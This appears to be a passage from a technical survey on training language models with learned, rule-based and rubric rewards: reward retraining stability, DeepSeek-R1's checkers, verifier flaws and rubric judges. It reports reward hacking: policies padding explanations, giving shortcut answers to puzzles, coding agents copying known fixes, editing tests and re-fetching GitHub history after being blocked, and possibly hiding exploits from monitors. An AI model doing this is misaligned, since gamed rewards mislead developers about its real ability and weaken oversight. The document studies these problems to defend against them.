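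In the language-model test, the correction had the advantage of extra labels, because it used the "true" preferences for all eight candidates while standard training used them only for the chosen one. These preferences came from the frozen Llama model rather than from people, and favored whichever response was more predictable to the model word by word. The policy started as a copy of the same model, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, as a KL penalty would.

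The lookahead version is the fairer comparison because it used no extra labels, but its lead was small. If the two policies were equally good, a lead at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, or 6% counting leads in either direction. Each method had only one training run. The judge was also told to penalise confident falsehoods, which favours a policy that declines to answer. When asked what percentage of the brain people use, for example, the policy trained with true preferences said it couldn't provide that information, while the standard policy said 2%. The main limitation is that the test compared the quality of the policies' answers and didn't measure whether standard training had collapsed.

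The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is *strongly convex*, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has a single lowest point. Otherwise the reward model may have no unique best response to the policy. This assumption failed for Gauthier and colleagues' small network, whose loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 points they checked during training. The approximate correction was less affected. It pushed the policy in nearly the same direction as a version that used the full curvature (the average cosine similarity was 0.96, where 1 means identical directions).

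In further runs of the ten-dimensional problem, widening the reward model's hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated collapse under standard training, without any correction. The length example suggests why. A reward model that could fit a curve, trained on answers of several lengths, would learn that answers get worse beyond 300 words, so the ordinary gradient would point the right way. In the language-model test, only the reward model's final layer was trainable, which severely limited its capacity. A company that trains its whole reward model may therefore see much less of this problem.

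### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) had already studied a more general version of the loop, in which predictions affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Retraining the bank's model on the new data then changes its predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data that results from its own use returns the same model. In reward training, the predictor is the reward model, and the data are labelled responses from a policy trained using that model.

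Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε × b / c < 1

The *sensitivity* ε is the furthest the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit, where the shift is how far the data points have to move on average. The constant b limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change, and c is the loss's minimum upward curvature. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εb/c, so the distance shrinks towards zero if εb/c is below 1.

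Their one-parameter example works like a forecast that people react to. Suppose the forecast is the change in a festival's attendance from last year, in thousands. Without a forecast, attendance would rise by 1. Each predicted thousand adds another ε thousand, because people like popular events. Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest result:

new forecast = 1 + ε × old forecast

With the usual squared error, b equals c, so the condition is |ε| < 1. The table shows four cases that start from a forecast of zero. In the last two, ε is negative because people avoid crowds.

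| Retraining | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 | ε = −1.5 | ε = −1.5, averaging all results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 | 1.75 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 8.13 | −1.63 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 13.19 | 3.44 | 0.40 |

When ε is 0.5, the forecast converges to 2, which is stable because a forecast of 2 produces a result of 2. When ε is 1.5, the forecast grows without limit, and when ε is −1.5, the forecast swings more and more widely.

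If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining diverges or cycles in some problems, though not necessarily in all. Perdomo and colleagues simulated about 18,000 loan applicants who adjusted their applications to suit a credit-scoring model. Updating the model by a single gradient step between deployments led to convergence at low sensitivities, although none of the settings met the theoretical condition for that method. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some non-convex losses under a different assumption about how the data respond.

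For reward models, sensitivity may be the harder condition to meet. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that optimising a flawed reward can make a policy jump abruptly from one kind of behaviour to another. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, and the policy always gives the higher-scoring one. Lowering the first reward by 0.02 makes the policy always give the other answer, so no finite ε bounds its sensitivity.

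A KL penalty smooths the jump. If training reaches the optimum, the odds between the two answers change by a factor of e^(0.02/β), where β is the penalty's strength. With β at 0.05, the value Ackermann and colleagues used, the factor is 1.5. With β at 0.0001, as in Wolf and colleagues' experiment, it is e²⁰⁰, effectively a complete switch.

Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result, however. The policy that writes worthless 600-word answers is also stable, because retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data react only weakly to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst one possible, even at sensitivities where retraining reliably converges to it. In reinforcement learning also, according to *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement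 Learning* (2026), reaching an optimal policy requires more specialised conditions than reaching a stable one.

### Why pooled data and fresh restarts may help

Pooling comparisons and restarting the policy were the best choices in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. The theory suggests several reasons why these choices could prevent alignment collapse. These reasons are inferences, because neither Wolf and colleagues nor Gauthier and colleagues tested them on language models.

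Pooling can stop a reward model from overcorrecting. In the last column of the festival table, each forecast is the average of all results so far, and the swings die out. A reward model might swing in a similar way if it overrates long answers. The policy then produces many of them, and a model retrained only on those may underrate them. Where ε is 1.5, however, pooling would only slow the growth.

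Pooling also preserves variety in the training data. Gauthier and colleagues prove that with a linear reward model and a policy that always responds optimally to it, retraining on only the latest output can never correct the relative weights of different features. Suppose the reward model gives 2 points for each unit of substance and 1 point for each unit of padding. In their set-up, the policy then writes answers with substance and padding in a ratio of 2 to 1. Every new answer has this ratio, so it is impossible to tell from the labels how much each feature contributes, and retraining only scales both weights by the same factor. An older answer with a different ratio would help to separate their contributions.

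The ten-dimensional experiment supports this explanation. Increasing the number of stored points from 1 to 500 did not consistently prevent collapse, because even 500 points covered only the latest 100 rounds. When the reward model kept training on every point collected since the start, standard training came close to the best result.

Restarting probably helps in a different way, by making the policy's responses varied again. A policy that continues from the previous round writes less varied responses, which give the next reward model little information about alternatives. The restarted policy also trains on a reward model that has been trained on labels of the previous policy's exploits, so those exploits should no longer earn high rewards.

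Restarting also brings training closer to the conditions of the convergence theorem, which assumes that the same reward model always leads to the same data, because the new responses depend on the current reward model and not on the policy's earlier history. But restarting does not make the policy less sensitive to small changes in the reward, and the new policy can still find new errors. Even with pooling and restarts, Wolf and colleagues saw the distribution of proxy scores diverge from that of the gold scores in every round once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point.

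## Mathematics and code: fixed checkers

Every retrained reward model is a new network with its own errors. For questions with a definite answer, developers can avoid this problem by using a program to check each response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines this method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), as fine-tuning a language model on rewards from automated checks. The checker usually stays fixed throughout training.

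### DeepSeek-R1's two rules

The Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model. It started from a language model that had only learned to predict text, and it used no human examples of reasoning. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a reward with two parts of equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

For a mathematics question, the policy puts its final answer in a box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For a programming problem, the checker runs the policy's code on a set of test cases. The policy earns the format reward by placing its reasoning between two tags that separate it from the answer. Neither the correctness check nor the format reward measures the quality of the reasoning.

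The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the training algorithm compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and four have the right answer. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If only one response is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare correct response gets more weight. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

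Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although the reward didn't directly score either behavior.

The KL penalty barely constrained the policy, because its coefficient β was only 0.001 and the team replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. Such a weak constraint would be risky with a learned reward model, but a program that compares two numbers is as accurate at step 10,000 as at step 1.

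Guo and colleagues say they did not use neural reward models in reasoning training because they had seen policies exploit such models during large-scale reinforcement learning. They add that retraining the models would take a lot of computing power and complicate training.

### Where DeepSeek still used learned rewards

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built its main model, R1, in several further stages, and the last of these did use learned rewards. It lasted 1,700 steps. Reasoning questions kept their rule-based rewards, but for general requests the team added two reward models:

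- The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the responses chosen at random. The team kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to favour long answers.
- The safety model learned from responses to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe.

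The policy trained on these preference rewards only in the final 400 steps. The supplementary material to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describes a longer run. Over about 700 steps, the helpfulness model's score rose while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is good evidence that the learned reward damaged reasoning. It doesn't show whether the answers also became less helpful, because the more trusted measure was a programming test. The run also didn't compare a learned reward with a checker on the same mathematics questions, so it supports DeepSeek's choice only indirectly.

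The short final stage still seems to have been worthwhile. R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard, two tests in which a language model compares answers to general requests. AIME accuracy barely changed (78.1% to 79.8%). However, the helpfulness model's training pairs came from a judge that used ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain on that test may come from R1 learning to write answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

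### What a checker gives and what it leaves out

A fixed checker gives the same response the same reward throughout training. The algorithm's stored estimates therefore don't become outdated through changes in the reward, and developers can compare scores from different points in the run. Rule-based rewards also take up no GPU memory, but they can be slow to compute. DeepSeek ran its checks in parallel with other work to hide the delay. Software engineering tasks took so long to evaluate that DeepSeek did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them.

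Qualities that the rule doesn't check can get worse without affecting the reward. R1-Zero, for example, mixed languages in its reasoning, and a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in. For R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually declined without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, but programming scores were slightly lower with the added reward.

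Rule-based checkers can also reject correct answers, because they sometimes fail to recognise equivalent ones, as Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*. For instance, a crude checker that expects "0.5" would reject "1/2", and training would then teach the policy to write decimals. Li and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims that an answer is correct should state which version of the checker the claim relies on.

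The main weakness of checking code with tests is that tests cover only some inputs. Suppose a function should sort a list, but no test list contains a repeated number. A function that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates would pass every test. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured how common such errors are in one published training set of records of a model fixing software bugs. Of 873 records, 19.4% contained a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the real fix in a situation that the bug report described.

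Better tests can narrow this gap. While preparing R1's initial training examples, DeepSeek needed tests for thousands of competition problems whose official tests were not public. It had a language model write candidate tests, discarded any that known correct solutions failed, and then selected tests that known wrong solutions failed.

Some tasks have no answer that a program can check. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. A program can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but not one written in ordinary prose. No dependable checker exists for writing, and Guo and colleagues describe large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem. Developers can instead have a model apply a rubric (a set of written criteria) or train a verifier alongside the policy.

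### Logic puzzles: listing the answers

A checker can accept an answer that gets every example right without doing what the task asks. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and lists which travel east and which travel west. The model has to find a general rule that explains the directions.

Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But a model can also answer "train 0 goes east". If the checker tests only whether an answer assigns the right direction to each train, both answers pass.

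To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars, left the colours and other properties alone, and checked the same answers again. The rule about red cars still works, but the other answer fails because there is no longer a train 0. They called an answer a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after renaming.

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles once. The table shows some of the results.

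| Model | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in all 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 368 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2% | 13 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 2% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2% | 0 |

Most shortcuts occurred on the harder puzzles. Some were disguised as rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote in one answer that a train goes east if it contains one of several cars it listed by name.

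Helff and colleagues argue that RLVR causes this behaviour, because none of the eight models they classed as trained without it used a shortcut. This comparison is weak evidence, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, which were trained with RLVR, also used no shortcuts. Olmo-3.1 provides better evidence, because it had the same kind of training as Olmo-3 32B but for longer, and it did use some shortcuts.

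A controlled experiment gives stronger support. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the puzzles for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check after renaming. In the run that used the original check, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the original score kept rising while the renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. In the other run, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment included only one run of each kind, on a single type of puzzle.

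The renaming check takes little compute and is easy to understand, but a policy could probably get past it too. An answer could describe each eastbound train by its full set of properties, such as "a train goes east if it has two red cars and one short blue car, or if it has…". Training showed no sign of another exploit, but the renamed score couldn't have detected this one, because such a list would still pass after renaming.

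### An exact verifier and its flawed copies

Some verifier flaws do more damage than others. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. In the task, access rules determine whether an AI agent's action is allowed or blocked, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The policy has to state the decision and name the features that explain it.

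The ten features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can try them all. For each decision, it finds every smallest set of features that settles the matter whatever the other features are. The exact verifier then combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of the named features that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of a sufficient set that the explanation names. Apart from penalties for excessive length and wrong decisions,

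true score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose three features determine a decision and the others are irrelevant. An explanation that names exactly those three scores 1. One that also names five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, so it scores 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact verifier and against flawed versions of it. Every run started from the same policy, which had a true score of 0.731. The table shows the final true scores on 96 cases from rule sets the policy had not trained on. Where two scores are given, they come from two runs.

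| Verifier used for training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Language model reads which features the explanation names | 0.865 |
| One access rule is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features count as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
| 5% chance of misreading each feature | 0.821 |
| 15% chance of misreading each feature | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% chance of misreading each feature | 0.641 |
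| Checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Measures recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 |

#### Errors that the policy exploited

The policy exploited the last two verifiers in the table by naming more features. Neither verifier penalises irrelevant features, so an explanation that names almost every feature gets full marks. In the two runs with the sufficiency verifier, the average number of named features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the first of these runs, the final policy scored 0.940 on the test cases according to the verifier, but its true score was 0.667. With the recall verifier, the final policy's verifier score was 0.974 and its true score was 0.692.

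#### Errors that left nothing to learn

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The policy almost always got the decision right, so all eight responses in a group usually earned the same reward and their advantages were zero. The policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. Its final score of 0.714 was within the margin of error of its starting score and well below the score reached with the exact verifier.

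A mathematics checker that checks only the final answer has the same weakness once the questions become too easy. Li and colleagues note that some developers therefore drop questions that the policy always or never answers correctly. This keeps the rewards varied, but the checker still doesn't evaluate the reasoning.

#### Random errors and harmless ones

Random misreadings gave the policy no consistent error to exploit, but they hid which explanations were better. With a 15% error rate for each of ten features, the verifier misreads at least one feature in about 80% of explanations. The outcome also depended on the training algorithm. In an earlier setup that did not limit the size of each update, the true score under this verifier collapsed to 0.083.

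The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but seldom ranked responses in the wrong order. In one run it gave the policy about 0.62 near the end of training, while the true score reached 0.875. The wrong scores did little harm because the algorithm only compares responses within a group. The language model was harmless for a similar reason, though Arunkumar and colleagues tested it in only one run.

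These results suggest testing a verifier before training by giving it pairs of explanations with known true scores and counting how often it scores the worse one higher. The decision-only verifier was wrong 50% of the time, the same as chance. The sufficiency verifier was wrong 21% of the time, and the one that merged similar features 3%. At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that scored explanations too high did more than twice as much damage as those that scored them too low.

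The size of the damage is less certain. Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency test ten times with a second version of the training software, varying the model and other settings. The policy always scored lower than one trained on the exact verifier, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. In one repeat, the decision-only verifier lowered the policy's score as much as the sufficiency verifier did, so a policy without a useful signal can also drift into worse behaviour.

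### Patching a checker

When developers find a flaw in a checker, they usually edit the program or the environment in which the policy works. Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands, provide many examples. In a typical task, the agent has to fix a bug in a real software project, and the checker runs the project's tests. The correct fix is often already public, so the agent can look it up. *LEGO-RL* (2026) lists several such problems and the developers' remedies:

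| Problem | How often, before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the correct fix in the project's version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to a single entry while the agent works |
| The agent downloads the correct fix | 1.9% | Restrict internet access |
| The agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits to them |
| The grading program itself applies the correct fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

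The last problem isn't the agent's doing, but it also makes the reward meaningless, because the agent can pass without fixing anything.

Blocking one way to find a task's solution often leads agents to another. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how agents could find fixes in the version history of their projects, a leak that other researchers had already reported. In later stages of training, agents tried to reconnect their copy of the project to GitHub or download its history with other commands, and the developers added a rule to block this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports a similar problem. After the developers removed the history from one group of tasks, an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average score of 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest, so the average reward alone would have greatly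 overstated the agents' ability.

A patch differs from refitting a learned reward model in that a developer can read it, test it and undo it. It also leaves the reward unchanged for any behaviour the new rule doesn't cover, whereas refitting can shift the scores of all responses, including scores that were already accurate. But a rule that blocks one download command doesn't block another, so the developer has to think of the general case. A reward model trained on examples of copied fixes might learn to mark down copying in general, though it might also mark down harmless uses of the same commands.

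Patches can introduce errors too. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, language models wrote new tests to close loopholes, and 61.9% of these tests rejected the correct fix. Training with such a test would give correct solutions no reward. Developers can catch these faulty tests by running each new test on the correct program as well as on the exploit. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an existing tool that works this way. It creates faulty versions of a program that pass the current tests, then writes new tests that reject those versions but accept the original.

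Developers can also look for flaws in the checker before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes *fuzzing* it, which means feeding it many unusual inputs to see what it wrongly accepts. But *The Verification Horizon* (2026) warns that closing known leaks in advance is not enough, because better policies find shortcuts that people didn't anticipate. It proposes monitoring what information the agent uses during training and correcting the reward for suspicious successes.

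Correcting rewards in this way could teach the policy to hide its exploits from the monitor. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, therefore leave the reward for a detected exploit unchanged and patch the affected task while training continues. In 20 controlled experiments, this reduced the rate of reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06%. The share of new tasks that the policy solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 21.7% to 46.7%. The method did better than penalising exploits, discarding them or strengthening the checker only before training. The target is no longer fixed, but the system changes only tasks in which it has detected an exploit, so the method still depends on detection.

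## Rubrics: written criteria applied by a model

No program can check whether medical advice is complete or a research report is useful. For such tasks, developers can use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that experts or a language model writes for each question. A judge model decides which criteria a response meets, and a formula turns its decisions into a reward. People can read the criteria, as they can read an expert-designed reward function, but the judge is a neural network and makes mistakes when applying them.

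### How one wrong judgement changes the winner

Each criterion has a weight. In a simple version,

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose someone asks how to treat a minor burn, and the policy writes two answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to cool the burn under running water | 5 | Met | Met |
| Warns against ice and explains why | 3 | Not met | Not met |
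| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Reward | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

Answer B warns against ice but gives no reason. If the judge fails to notice that the reason is missing, B's reward rises to 8/10, above A's. If these two answers form a whole group in DeepSeek's training algorithm, correct judgements give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, and this single mistake swaps these values.

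The reward can also be wrong when the judge makes no mistake. An answer that recommends putting butter on the burn loses no points, because no criterion covers butter. The designer could add a criterion with a negative weight for that fault, but only after thinking of it.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI built an earlier hybrid to teach a chatbot which requests to refuse and how. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke a simplified example policy into yes-or-no statements, for instance that a response contains a short apology or that it contains judgmental language. A judge model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the method adds the result to the score from an ordinary learned reward model:

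total reward = reward model's score + sum of (weight × probability)

An algorithm chose the weights for the human-written rules. For each prompt, a language model wrote one ideal response, two flawed ones and one unacceptable one. The algorithm then adjusted about 20 weights until the total reward for better responses was at least 1 point higher than for worse ones, wherever possible. Fitting the weights took a few minutes on a laptop.

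In a blind evaluation by members of the research team, the rules gave a better balance than human safety labels did:

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules' lead over no safety training is within the margin of error here. Their benefit is clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real chat logs, where the share of responses without unsafe content rose from 69–86% to 95–96%, depending on the classifier.

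Rules were also quicker to correct than human labels. The first policy trained on human labels refused every safe request in the test set because the data contained too few examples of bad refusals, and the team had to repair the data and train again. When a judge misapplies a rule, a developer can edit its instructions, and the change applies to all responses at once. But the method needs an accurate judge. On 518 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest judge averaged 44% accuracy and the largest 94%. Mu and colleagues also expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as essay writing.

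### When the judge makes mistakes

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a policy exploits a judge's mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or scientific questions, each with its own fixed rubric. The reward came from one judge, either the weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but did not influence training. Any gap between the judge's scores and the panel's therefore came from the judging, not the rubric.

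Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medical, science) | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
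| New credits that the panel rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score at the start | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| HealthBench score at step 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| HealthBench score at step 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and the policy then lost about a fifth of its gain while the training reward kept rising. With the strong judge, the score improved until step 350 and then stayed roughly level. Larger policies did not solve the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

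That share covers only new credits, and it can rise without any increase in false ones. If 39 of 100 new credits are false, the share is 39%. If the false credits stay at 39 and the genuine ones fall from 61 to 21, the share is 65%. The gap between the training judge's reward and the panel's is therefore stronger evidence of exploitation. In the medical run, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then fell to 0.36 while the training judge's reward kept rising.

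Some of the strong judge's disputed credits may also be correct. Measured against the verdicts of medical and science experts, the strong judge and the individual panel members all scored around 80 out of 100, while the weak judge scored about 75.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In 36% of 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit, the response met only part of a criterion, as in the burn example. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic instead of the specific claim. These proportions hardly changed during training.

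Because a panel of three large models is expensive to run, Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. If the average log-probability per token is −1.0 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

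### When the rubric leaves something out

The strong judge left another problem, which the HealthBench scores could not fully show because HealthBench also uses rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original medical policy with the one trained by the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original on 78.4%. Its average ratings without the rubrics, from 1 to 7, suggest why:

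| | Original policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts that a good answer should contain but can't list every way it could be false or irrelevant. This weighting gave the policy a strong incentive to add material. Its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

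A better judge can't fix this, because it would correctly credit the added facts but still have no criterion for most of the added errors. It did reduce the damage, since according to one panel member, the overall rating on medical questions fell by 0.95 points with the strong judge and 2.26 with the weak one.

The size of the decline depends partly on how the panel judged. The panel had instructions to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one, which probably counted against the trained policy. No people compared the two policies' answers, and each setting had only one training run. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether a rubric with more weight on errors would have prevented the decline.

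### OnlineRubrics: new criteria from pairs of responses

If experts can't foresee every fault, a language model can look for faults as they appear. OnlineRubrics, a method that Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, adds criteria to a human-written rubric during training. At each step, it does the following for each prompt:

1. The current policy and a comparison policy each write responses. The comparison policy is either the original one or the one from the previous step.
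2. A language model (o3-mini) reads eight pairs, each with one response from either policy. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria with weights. Its instructions tell it to look for signs of reward hacking.
3. The model merges overlapping criteria, which leaves about eight.
4. A judge (GPT-4.1-mini) scores the current policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and the policy trains on the result.

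When the same prompt comes up again, the method starts from the human-written rubric and draws up new additions.

Rezaei and colleagues motivate this with a bound. If a complete rubric exists and the true reward is the weighted sum of its criteria, then

error in the policy's update ≤ C × total weight of the missing criteria

where C depends on how strongly the policy's probabilities react to its parameters. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10, adding criteria worth 6 cuts the bound by 60%. This holds only if the additions belong in the complete rubric, have the right weights, and the judge applies them correctly. A mistaken criterion would add an error of its own.

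The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 1,500 general prompts and 1,900 expert questions in science and mathematics. The fixed rubrics contained only the human-written criteria.

| | Before training | Fixed rubric | New criteria, original policy for comparison | New criteria, previous policy for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.0% | 46.4% | 54.0% | 55.0% |
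| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 28.2% | 28.0% | 31.5% | 30.4% |
| ArenaHard win rate | 50.0% | 52.4% | 55.7% | 56.5% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 34.7% | 36.2% | 37.6% | 38.1% |
| Score on human-written general rubrics | 55.4 | 61.0 | 62.7 | 63.2 |

Updating the rubric beat keeping it fixed on every measure, but much of the largest gain came from longer answers. The fixed rubric raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16 points, but that gain disappeared after correcting for length, which fits the finding that rubrics tend to reward longer answers. The updated rubrics kept a gain of 2 to 3 points after the correction.

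A simpler method, adding the same list of general requirements to every rubric with no updates, did nearly as well on this measure, with a length-corrected win rate of 30.3%. But it reached only 53.8% on ArenaHard.

Drawing criteria from single responses instead of pairs gave 48.1% on AlpacaEval before the length correction and 51.1% on ArenaHard. Rezaei and colleagues conclude that comparing responses helps the model find useful criteria. But the single responses came from the original policy, so the scores may also be lower because the model was never given responses from the current policy.

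### DR Tulu: rubrics that follow the policy's searches

Research reports pose an extra difficulty, because the person or model that writes the rubric may not know the facts. DR Tulu is an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained it with rubrics that draw on searches and change as it learns:

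1. Before training, the system searches the web for each question. A language model (GPT-4.1) uses the results to write initial criteria, which stay in force throughout. For some questions, an existing dataset supplies them instead.
2. At each training step, the policy carries out its own searches and writes several reports on the same question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these reports, the search results behind them and the current rubric. It can add positive criteria for strengths or newly found facts, and negative ones for faults. Its instructions ask for no more than five, or none if the rubric already covers everything.
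4. A judge (GPT-4.1-mini) gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and the policy trains on the weighted total. Smaller rewards for format, searching and citations supplement it.
5. The system calculates how much the scores on each added criterion vary between reports. It removes criteria with no variation and keeps a limited number of those with the most.

The last step saves computation. If four reports all score 1 on a criterion, that criterion raises their rewards equally and doesn't affect which report the algorithm favours. If they score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the system is likely to keep the criterion.

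Shao and colleagues compared this with training on the initial search-based criteria alone. The model trained on the fixed criteria scored up to 2 points lower on average across three tests of long answers, and the gap widened as training continued. This difference is a modest part of the benefit from reinforcement learning, since the full, longer training run raised the average on four tests from 53.9 to 65.6.

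The source of the initial criteria mattered too. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the starting policy averaged 54.7. After training, the average was 54.8 with a single general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote for each question from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. The search-based criteria were also more specific. About 56% of them stated a particular fact that the answer should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory. A policy can satisfy a vague criterion such as "discusses benchmarks" with a passing mention or an invented result.

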